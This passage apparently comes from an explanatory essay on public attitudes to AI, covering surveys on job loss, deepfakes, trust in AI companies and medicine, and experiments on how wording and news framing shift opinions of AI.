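The researchers write that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired. In industries that use a lot of AI, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, similarly reports that among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, employment just after college fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

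If AI mainly reduces hiring, an office worker can reasonably feel safe in her own job and still worry about her daughter's prospects. But AI may account for only part of the shortfall. Burning Glass also mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. The estimated shortfall also depends on the assumption that white-collar work would have kept growing as it did before 2020. Pew asked about the next 20 years, so current figures can't show whether the 71% are right.

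The job losses people imagine are rather different from those in these statistics. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, who imagines "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" on the motorway near his home. He fears for other people's jobs and his own. A driverless truck is easier to picture than a job advertisement that a company never published, so people may be right that AI threatens jobs but wrong about whose jobs it threatens first.

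Concern for other workers also affects what people want from politicians. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritise protecting workers, far more than the three in ten workers who fear for their own jobs. Some may want protection in case they need it themselves, and others may value jobs for the identity they provide as well as the pay.

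### Deepfakes: who will be fooled?

A deepfake is a picture, video or recording that AI has made or altered so that someone appears to say or do something they never did. People worry about different victims of deepfakes. A voter might believe a faked speech, a grandfather might send money to someone imitating his grandson's voice, and a woman might find her face in a pornographic video.

*Behind the Deepfake* (2024) reports a survey of 1,403 adults who were representative of the British population. About 90% were concerned about deepfakes, but only 15% said they had been exposed to harmful ones, so at least three quarters were concerned without having knowingly come across a harmful deepfake. Some may have seen one without recognising it, and others may have been worried about what could happen to them or other people in the future.

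Men were more likely than women to report exposure to deepfakes, but women were more afraid of them. This makes sense if many women fear being deceived by a deepfake less than appearing in one, which they can't prevent by being good at spotting fakes. *Behind the Deepfake* cites a 2019 estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online were nonconsensual pornography, mostly of women.

People may also worry about deepfakes because they think others are easier to fool than they are. This is an example of the third-person effect, the tendency to believe that media influence other people more than oneself, which the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named in 1983. Researchers measure it by asking people how likely they are to be fooled and how likely the average person is, then comparing the answers.

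Suppose people estimate, on average, that they have a 20% chance of falling for a particular deepfake and that the average person has a 50% chance. Any one person could be right on both counts, but the group's two estimates can't both be right, because the average person's chance is the average of everyone's chances. People must be underestimating their own gullibility, overestimating other people's, or both. To find out which, researchers would have to show them real and fake videos and count their mistakes. If 50% fell for the deepfake, people would have been right about others and far too confident about themselves.

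In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 56% of Americans were very or somewhat confident that they could tell a real video or recording from an AI-generated one. In the same poll, 28% said they had shared a video that they later learned was made with AI. The people who shared one might all be among those who weren't confident, so these two figures don't establish that Americans are overconfident. The share of people who have been fooled is probably higher than 28%, since that figure leaves out anyone who never discovered the mistake.

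Quinnipiac's results show that many people have learned from experience that they can be fooled, which ought to make deepfakes feel like a personal threat as well as a social one. The results can't show a third-person effect, because Quinnipiac asked people only about themselves.

### Corporate power: the technology or its owners?

People can also fear that a few companies will collect most of the gains from AI and make decisions for everyone else. In the ABC poll, 54% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality, with 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans holding this view. People at different income levels gave similar answers, which suggests the concern is more a judgment about society than a fear of becoming poorer.

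Corporate power is harder to picture than a driverless truck, but people can see the data centres that run AI. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 65% of Americans would oppose one in their community. Of those, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. These worries are not mainly about who controls AI, but they can make a distant company's decision seem personal.

Trust in AI companies is low. In September 2026, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies, including 45% who had none. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses a lot or somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but above the levels of 2023 and 2024.

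But few people think the companies are simply malicious. In its May poll, CBS News asked Americans what AI companies and their developers are trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI.

| Suggested aim | Share who said yes |
|---|---|
| Replace human workers with AI | 78% |
| Give themselves more power | 78% |
| Make scientific and medical advancements | 71% |
| Make tasks easier for people | 68% |

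People could say yes to all four. Since 78% and 71% add up to 149%, at least 49% must have thought the companies want both more power and scientific progress. Those people might welcome a new cancer drug from an AI company and still object to how much influence it has.

Several findings suggest that people distrust the companies behind AI more than the technology itself. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that 79% of voters in June 2026 felt that they controlled technology rather than the other way round, the same share as nearly 30 years earlier. Democrats and Republicans use the same chatbots but differ in their views of the companies. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lack confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Two years earlier, the parties hardly differed. In the studies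 that Biały and colleagues reviewed, people trusted public institutions and universities with health data or AI more than they trusted companies.

But many people don't trust the technology either. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 76% said they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever, close to the 74% who distrusted the companies' leaders in September. Quinnipiac also asked in September whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents doing so on their own. 52% were more concerned about humans, and 33% about AI agents. Some of the 52% may have been thinking of criminals or governments rather than companies.

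Researchers could use an experiment to separate distrust of companies from distrust of the technology itself. They would describe the same medical AI system to everyone, but randomly tell each person that either a technology company or a public hospital runs it. If people trusted the hospital's system much more, their main objection would be to the company. If they had little trust in either, they would be objecting to the technology.

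### Hopes for medicine, fears of misuse

People are more hopeful about AI's effect on medicine than about its effect on society in general. In a survey that the Annenberg Public Policy Center ran in February and March 2026, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, but only 17% expected a positive effect on the United States as a whole. At least 40% therefore expected AI to help medical research without expecting it to be good for the country overall.

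*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* surveyed 330 Americans, recruited to resemble the population in age, sex, ethnicity and politics. On a website, they described their fears and hopes about AI in their own words and rated the strength of each from 0 to 10. The researchers counted 86 different fears and 75 different hopes. They compared these with the 56 fears and 71 hopes they found in *Time* magazine's 2023 interviews with 100 influential people in AI, including company founders, scientists and artists. The table lists the most common themes and how many times each came up.

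| Public | Influential people in AI |
|---|---|
| Fewer jobs (144) | Fewer jobs (13) |
| Better social services, especially medicine (74) | Loss of privacy (12) |
| Irresponsible use (66) | Irresponsible use (11) |
| Higher productivity (65) | More innovation (10) |
| Misinformation, including deepfakes (55) | Global conflict (8) |

Fears about jobs came first in both groups. One member of the public expected companies to prefer AI to workers because it needs no health insurance or time off. People hoped AI would benefit society as well as themselves. Hopes about productivity were often personal, such as help with emails or shopping lists, while hopes about medicine were for society, such as curing diseases.

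The 86 fears and 75 hopes don't show that the public was more afraid than hopeful, because they are counts of distinct ideas, and a fear that 100 people shared counts only once. The ratings would be a better guide. The researchers report that hope was slightly stronger, by 0.8 points on average, but their printed formula subtracts hope from fear, the opposite of what they describe, so the direction of the result is somewhat uncertain.

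The comparison with influential people is also uneven. Members of the public had to fill in both cards, whereas *Time*'s journalists asked about each person's own achievements, which would produce more hopes. The interviews also can't establish whether influential people talk about regulation to distract from their interest in making money, as the researchers suggest.

Polls from autumn 2026 show the same mixture of hope and fear. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances but worried about jobs, and that most feared AI models would act on their own to harm people. Respondents wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI might threaten human survival.

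In the ABC poll in October, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it. One in three saw a high risk of human extinction. Only 34% saw a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier, which is surprising because many chatbot users already find that it does. Although about half of adults don't use chatbots, 30% of all adults in Pew's February survey said chatbots helped their productivity, and just 5% said they hurt it.

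### Are people too optimistic about themselves?

One explanation for the gap between how people judge AI's effects on themselves and on society is that they expect bad things to happen to others more than to themselves. In 1980, the psychologist Neil Weinstein called this "unrealistic optimism" after finding that students tended to rate their own chances of misfortune as below average. The same tendency could make a worker think that AI will take somebody else's job.

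Another explanation is that people are right that AI benefits them but harms society. Society consists of individuals, though, so if AI makes everyone in a town $600 a year worse off, all of them should say that it is bad for both society and themselves. A majority can correctly say "good for me, bad for society" only if the losses fall heavily on a minority, or if some of the harm is to things that people don't count as part of their own lives, such as fair elections.

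Suppose that AI saves 80 people in a town of 100 the equivalent of $500 a year each, and costs the other 20 people $5,000 each in lost earnings:

80 × $500 − 20 × $5,000 = −$60,000

The town loses $60,000, again an average of $600 per person. But 80% of its people gain, and nobody is deceiving themselves.

Job loss fits this pattern well if it falls mostly on people trying to start a career. Deepfakes fit it partly, because they harm a few people greatly through fraud or sexual humiliation but also give everyone a little more reason to doubt what they see. Corporate power fits less well. If a few companies gained too much influence over the country, most people would feel the effects, so they would need to count them when judging how AI affects them personally.

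The group differences in Pew's survey support both explanations to some extent. If people judge their own situation accurately, those in a weaker position should see less of a gap between themselves and society. The gap was smaller among people with lower incomes (11 points) than among those with upper incomes (20 points). But adults under 30, who have the most to fear from a shortage of entry-level jobs, had a gap of 17 points, about the same as everyone else's. Many of them may be too optimistic about their own careers or expect to be good enough at using AI to benefit from it.

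An April 2026 Fox News poll of voters casts doubt on the idea that people are optimistic only about themselves. Balara (2026) reports how many voters thought AI mostly helps or mostly hurts various parts of life.

| Effect on | Helps | Hurts | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 13% | 63% | −50 |
| Creating jobs in the US | 21% | 56% | −35 |
| The national economy | 27% | 42% | −15 |
| People's daily lives | 33% | 38% | −5 |
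| Your own personal life | 26% | 30% | −4 |

Voters were hardly more negative about people's daily lives than about their own. Their views varied much more by subject, and were most negative on privacy and jobs. People may therefore answer more negatively about "society" than about themselves because "society" makes them think of unemployment and surveillance, while a question about their own lives makes them think of the chatbot on their phone. They may even leave out harms they expect to suffer themselves. Roughly seven in ten people in Pew's February survey expected AI to make their personal information less secure, but only 31% expected its overall effect on them to be negative. Some may have forgotten about privacy when they answered, and others may have decided that a useful tool was worth the loss of privacy.

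To measure how over-optimistic workers are, researchers could ask several thousand of them how likely they are to lose their job to AI within two years, then check how many did. If the average estimate was 3% and 6% lost their jobs to AI, workers would have been too optimistic. If 3% did, they would have judged their own risk correctly, no matter how pessimistic they were about everyone else's. The researchers would also need to follow people looking for their first job, whom a survey of workers would miss.

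## How wording and news stories change people's view of AI, and for how long

A pollster's question can bring one effect of AI to mind rather than another, and news stories and company announcements might do the same. If so, an editor could make readers more hopeful or more worried about AI without printing anything false.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of message frame. In the first, the writer states the same fact in different words. A journalist could write that nobody fully understands how the models behind chatbots "think and make the decisions they do", or that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". In the second, the writer emphasizes different facts. One article on AI and the environment might report that AI can cut energy use in buildings, and another that AI may need as much electricity as a whole country.

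It is usually sensible for readers to change their minds about AI after learning about its electricity use, because they are responding to new information. A journalist's choice of verb doesn't give them any. The distinction isn't sharp, though, because wording can also make a claim about AI. The phrase "how they think," for example, implies that the models do think.

### The same facts in other words

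Tversky and Kahneman reversed most people's choice between two disease programmes just by rewording them, so wording might also affect how people see AI. Critics of describing AI in human terms worry that words such as "thinks" and "hallucinates" lead people to overestimate AI, trust it too much or fear it for the wrong reasons.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human-like language changes people's view of it. They recruited Americans through Prolific between January and May 2026 and analysed the answers of 815 who passed a reading test. Most read seven or eight pages of news articles, press releases and white papers about either large language models or the recommendation systems that suggest videos and products. The researchers had edited each text into two versions with the same content,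 one that used human-like language and a plainer one. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about AI, such as whether it will replace human workers and whether it is good for society.

The wording made almost no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, 12 of their 13 measures favoured human-like language having no effect, and the other was inconclusive. They used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the results are under two hypotheses. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of "no effect" means the results are five times as probable if the wording has no effect as if it has one. Evidence of this kind is more informative than an ordinary non-significant result, which may only mean that the sample was too small.

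Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, and afterwards they saw its effect on society as less positive (the Bayes factor in favour of a change was about 147,000). They also became less confident that testing can make AI safe. But the testing questions differed before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order, so the questions themselves may explain part of that shift. The articles did not clearly change people's fear of losing control of AI, and the evidence favoured little or no change in whether they expected AI to replace human workers.

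An earlier survey of 954 people, *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), found that human-like descriptions of imaginary products had little effect on trust by themselves, though they seemed to matter for some types of product. These results also fit the metaphors for AI that Cheng and colleagues collected from Americans. The metaphors became more human-like over a year in which concern about AI hardly changed.

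The name of a technology may matter more than the verbs around it. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues showed each of 397 people, most of them in Britain, one of ten terms for a technology. People regarded "artificial intelligence" as more human-like than most of the other terms, and as harder to control than a "computer program" or a "robot". The choice of term explained 44% of the differences in how familiar the technology seemed and 14% of the differences in how controllable it seemed. But it did not significantly affect whether people thought the technology would do better than a human at 13 tasks, such as evaluating X-rays and predicting the weather.

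In a second experiment, 622 people read about a worker named Chris. In one version of the story, a system assigned him maintenance work in a factory, and in another it evaluated his calls with customers. The researchers varied what they called the system, and in some versions a human manager made the decision instead. Overall, people considered the decision fairer when it came from an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it came from "artificial intelligence". They also trusted an "algorithm", a "sophisticated statistical model" and a "robot" more than "artificial intelligence". The term had no effect on how just people rated the procedure on a seven-question measure.

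The best-rated term varied by job. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the most favourable ratings for evaluating calls and the least favourable for assigning maintenance work.

Langer and colleagues argue that the choice of term can determine whether one study confirms another. Lee had earlier found no significant difference between people's trust in an algorithm and in a human manager to assign work. Langer and colleagues got the same result with "computer program" and "robot", but found significantly less trust in the system than in the manager with four other terms. One of the four was "algorithm", the word Lee had used, so wording can't be the whole explanation. Only about 44 people read each of the 14 versions of the story, and in groups that small, chance can easily make a difference significant for one word but not for another.

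In two more recent studies, Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026) found that people preferred the term "algorithm" to "chatbot" (*The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*). Langer and colleagues ran their experiments before the release of ChatGPT, and people's associations with these words may also have changed since then.

If management at the textbook publisher had called the AI assistant "scheduling software", the administrator might have found it more familiar at first, but by Friday he would still have worked out that it could do most of his job.

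### Different facts

People might care more about what an AI system can do than about its name. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 2,702 Americans read about an imaginary AI assistant called Corion. Some read that Corion acted independently and had once turned itself on when a cool breeze changed the room's temperature, while others read that it could never turn itself on.

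In the first experiment, with 254 people, describing Corion as independent raised ratings of its autonomy from 12 to 75 out of 100. But it raised people's sense that AI in general may be harmful by only about half a point on a seven-point scale, or 0.28 standard deviations. In the largest experiment, with 1,451 people, this second increase was about 0.1 standard deviations. Describing Corion as independent did not affect support for banning advanced AI in any of the three experiments that varied its independence.

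Pauketat and colleagues also varied whether Corion had feelings, and the results were inconsistent. In the second experiment, people who read that it had feelings saw AI as more harmful and were more in favour of bans. In the third, they saw AI as no more harmful and were less in favour of bans. In the fourth and largest, there was no effect on either. The researchers suggest that the arrival of ChatGPT may have changed how people responded between the second experiment and the third. Or reading about a machine with feelings may have no reliable effect on how threatening AI seems.

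Corion is fictional, so people had little reason to change their minds about real AI. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, used real projections. They randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Two groups read that AI could reduce energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with energy-efficiency policies and cleaner electricity. Two others read that building AI into every Google search would use as much electricity a year as Ireland. The fifth group read nothing. The table shows how much the messages changed people's average answers, on scales from −100 to 100, compared with the fifth group. Brackets mark differences that were not statistically significant.

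| Subject of the question | Positive message | Negative message |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI's effect on humanity | (+1.8) | −10.5 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | (−4.2) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Planned use of chatbots | (−0.6) | −9.3 |

People who read no message gave AI's effect on the environment an average score of 8.5, which is slightly optimistic. A one-paragraph positive message raised the average to about 29, and a negative one lowered it to about −21, which is on the pessimistic side of neutral. It made little difference whether the text cited a scientist or a news article.

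The negative message also made people more pessimistic about what AI will do for humanity, as the affect heuristic would suggest if the message left them with a bad feeling about AI. The positive message had no such effect. Bad news may affect a wider range of attitudes than good news, but Brodeur and colleagues point out that the messages also differed in subject. The positive one was about energy in buildings, while the negative one was about AI in general and named ChatGPT. That could explain why only the negative message put people off chatbots, and why the positive message had more effect on support for the heating subsidy. Support for the subsidy also fell after the negative message, but this result was not statistically significant without adjustments for people's background.

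Although the positive message was about efficient heating, it also made people without a paid chatbot subscription 8 points more willing to buy one. Some people may think of all these products simply as "AI".

### Whether one worry crowds out another

Some critics argue that warnings about human extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim through three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions, about AI's extinction risk, its present harms or its benefits. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times*.

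Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they raised people's belief that AI could cause such harms by 0.18 points. In the second, they lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict, but this was just short of statistical significance after adjusting for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such fall.

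Throughout, people considered present harms from AI more likely than a catastrophe, and AI more capable of causing them. These results are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people forget about misinformation. But people can rate every risk as very worrying, whereas governments have limited money and newspapers have limited space. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that warnings about extinction could still affect research funding and regulators' attention, even if they don't reduce public concern about other harms.

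### Why a first impression might last

If a short text can shift people's views, the one they read first may matter a great deal. In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch read students a list of words that described a person as intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious. Other students heard the same words in reverse order. Those who heard "intelligent" first generally formed a better impression of the person than those who heard "envious" first. Psychologists call this greater influence of earlier information the primacy effect.

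Asch thought that the first words changed the meaning of the rest. Stubbornness can seem like firmness in an intelligent person and like spite in an envious one. Another explanation is that people pay less attention to the later words. Either could happen with AI. Someone who first hears that AI invents facts may take a chatbot's confident answer as bluffing, or may stop paying attention before reading about its successes.

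But Asch's students heard six words in a few seconds about a person they would never meet. In 1957 Abraham Luchins gave people two conflicting paragraphs about a boy called Jim, and found that the first influenced them less if they did something else before reading the second. With AI, months can pass between a worrying headline and a useful answer. People who use AI also keep getting new evidence about it. If the illustrator expects the publisher's AI assistant to ruin her pictures, she can check the results every Thursday to see whether it does.

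Impressions of AI can also go out of date because the technology changes. Someone who decided in 2023 that chatbots were bad at mathematics, for example, has good reason to check again. By contrast, people usually assume that a stranger's character is fairly stable, so early evidence about it stays relevant.

Many people's first encounter with AI is hard to identify. It might have been a science fiction film, a news story about ChatGPT or a phone's voice assistant.

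First impressions could nevertheless last if they influence which evidence people notice and accept. Because of selective attention, the administrator, who sees the assistant as a threat, may remember the one meeting it booked for the wrong day and forget the fifty it booked correctly. In motivated reasoning, people judge evidence more harshly when they dislike its conclusion. If the assistant performs well in a trial, the administrator may argue that the trial was too short, an objection he wouldn't have raised if it had performed badly.

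*A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (Cun, Ren and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence of bias in how people judge AI's reasoning. The researchers asked 129 people to rate the logic of two texts on the same topic, one written by AI and one by a person. They didn't reveal which was which, but about nine in ten people recognised the AI's text. People who rated it lower tended to say that AI in general is weak at reasoning, and they often gave one-sided explanations for their ratings. When people who had been taught about logical reasoning preferred the human text, 82% of the reasons they gave for its rating were entirely positive.

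Cun and colleagues conclude that existing views of AI bias people's judgments. However, participants described their views of AI writing after rating the texts, so a poor text may have lowered their opinion of AI instead. The experiment also used only one pair of texts, and the human one may have been better. A stronger test would give everyone the same text, randomly telling half that a person wrote it and half that AI did. If people who distrust AI rated the text lower only when they believed AI wrote it, their prior view would be the likely cause.

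Other evidence suggests that people do revise their views. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, information about AI changed workers' opinions even when it contradicted their earlier views, and the change was still there days later. The recent rise in concern among young Americans also shows that many people's views of AI were not fixed early on.

### How long a change lasts

Brodeur and colleagues measured people's views in the same session as the reading, as did Hou and colleagues. Some participants may have given the answer the text seemed to call for, and others may have changed their minds only briefly. Brodeur and colleagues leave the question of how long their effects last to future research.

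Two studies followed people for longer, but they measured how well AI can change people's minds on political issues, not their attitudes to AI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed politics with a chatbot for an average of nine minutes. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect on their views remained.

If the same share of Brodeur and colleagues' positive effect lasted, it would fall from 20.5 points to between 7 and 9 after a month. The real figure could well be lower, since people may remember a conversation better than a paragraph. The chatbot was also 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message.

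*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a longer follow-up of 2,782 people, five to ten months after a conversation with an AI or a human persuader. The AI's effect on their attitudes had shrunk substantially but was still detectable, while the human persuaders' effect was not detectable. In another experiment, about donations to charity, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. These studies suggest that a single message can have a small effect for months, but most of its initial effect will probably disappear. They can't show whether the same is true of messages about AI, which people may hear more about in the meantime.

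### Does the news lead opinion or follow it?

Experiments show that articles can change readers' views of AI, but they don't measure how much real news coverage has done so. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared two Swiss surveys, from 2022 and 2023. Between the surveys, people became less willing to accept AI and wanted more human control over it, particularly in decisions such as medical diagnosis. Swiss news organisations published a great deal about AI during this period, and the researchers suggest that stories about AI inventing facts and being biased made people more sceptical.

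They did not test this, and there are other explanations. Editors may have published more stories about AI's failures because readers were already worried. The release of ChatGPT could also have affected both the news and public opinion, since journalists wrote about it while the public tried it. The sharp rise in American concern after December 2022 is hard to attribute to news alone for the same reason, because people were reading about chatbots and using them for the first time.

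The Swiss researchers also found that acceptance changed differently across the country's language regions, and they attribute part of this to differences in news coverage. Comparing the regions is more useful because ChatGPT became available in all of them at about the same time. But French-speaking and German-speaking Switzerland also differ in ways unrelated to news coverage, and the researchers say the coverage still needs systematic analysis.

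Researchers could test whether news stories change people's view of AI by having local newspapers run the same series on AI in different, randomly chosen weeks. If opinion shifted in each town just after its newspaper ran the series, the coverage was probably the cause. A national event would better explain a shift that happened everywhere at once.

### Competing messages, repetition and choice

Outside experiments, people often hear both sides. None of Brodeur and colleagues' groups read both the positive and the negative message. If the two effects simply added up, someone who read both would end up almost exactly neutral:

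8.5 + 20.5 − 29.4 = −0.4

A reader who sees both messages might follow whichever seemed more convincing, or the one they read last. So each message can have a large effect on a separate group even if public opinion hardly changes, as long as the public hears both about equally often.

Repetition could make an effect larger. Suppose that one article a week moves a reader's opinion by 2 points, and that three quarters of the accumulated effect survives until the next article. After the second article the total is 0.75 × 2 + 2, or 3.5 points, and after the third it is about 4.6. It gradually approaches a limit:

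2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 points

An experiment with one article would probably miss the 2 points, even if years of similar articles had a noticeable effect. So Hou and colleagues' result doesn't rule out that human-like language matters in the long run. But the calculation assumes that the tenth article influences readers as much as the first, and they may well stop responding to a message they have heard before.

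People also choose what to read. The researchers paid participants to read texts that many would otherwise have skipped, and Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who failed the reading test. In everyday life, an article about AI's electricity use may mostly reach people who already dislike AI and are unlikely to become much more negative. Researchers could measure how much this choice matters by asking people which of several articles they would read, then assigning them one at random. If the articles mainly changed the minds of people who wouldn't have chosen them, real news coverage would affect opinion much less than the experiments suggest.
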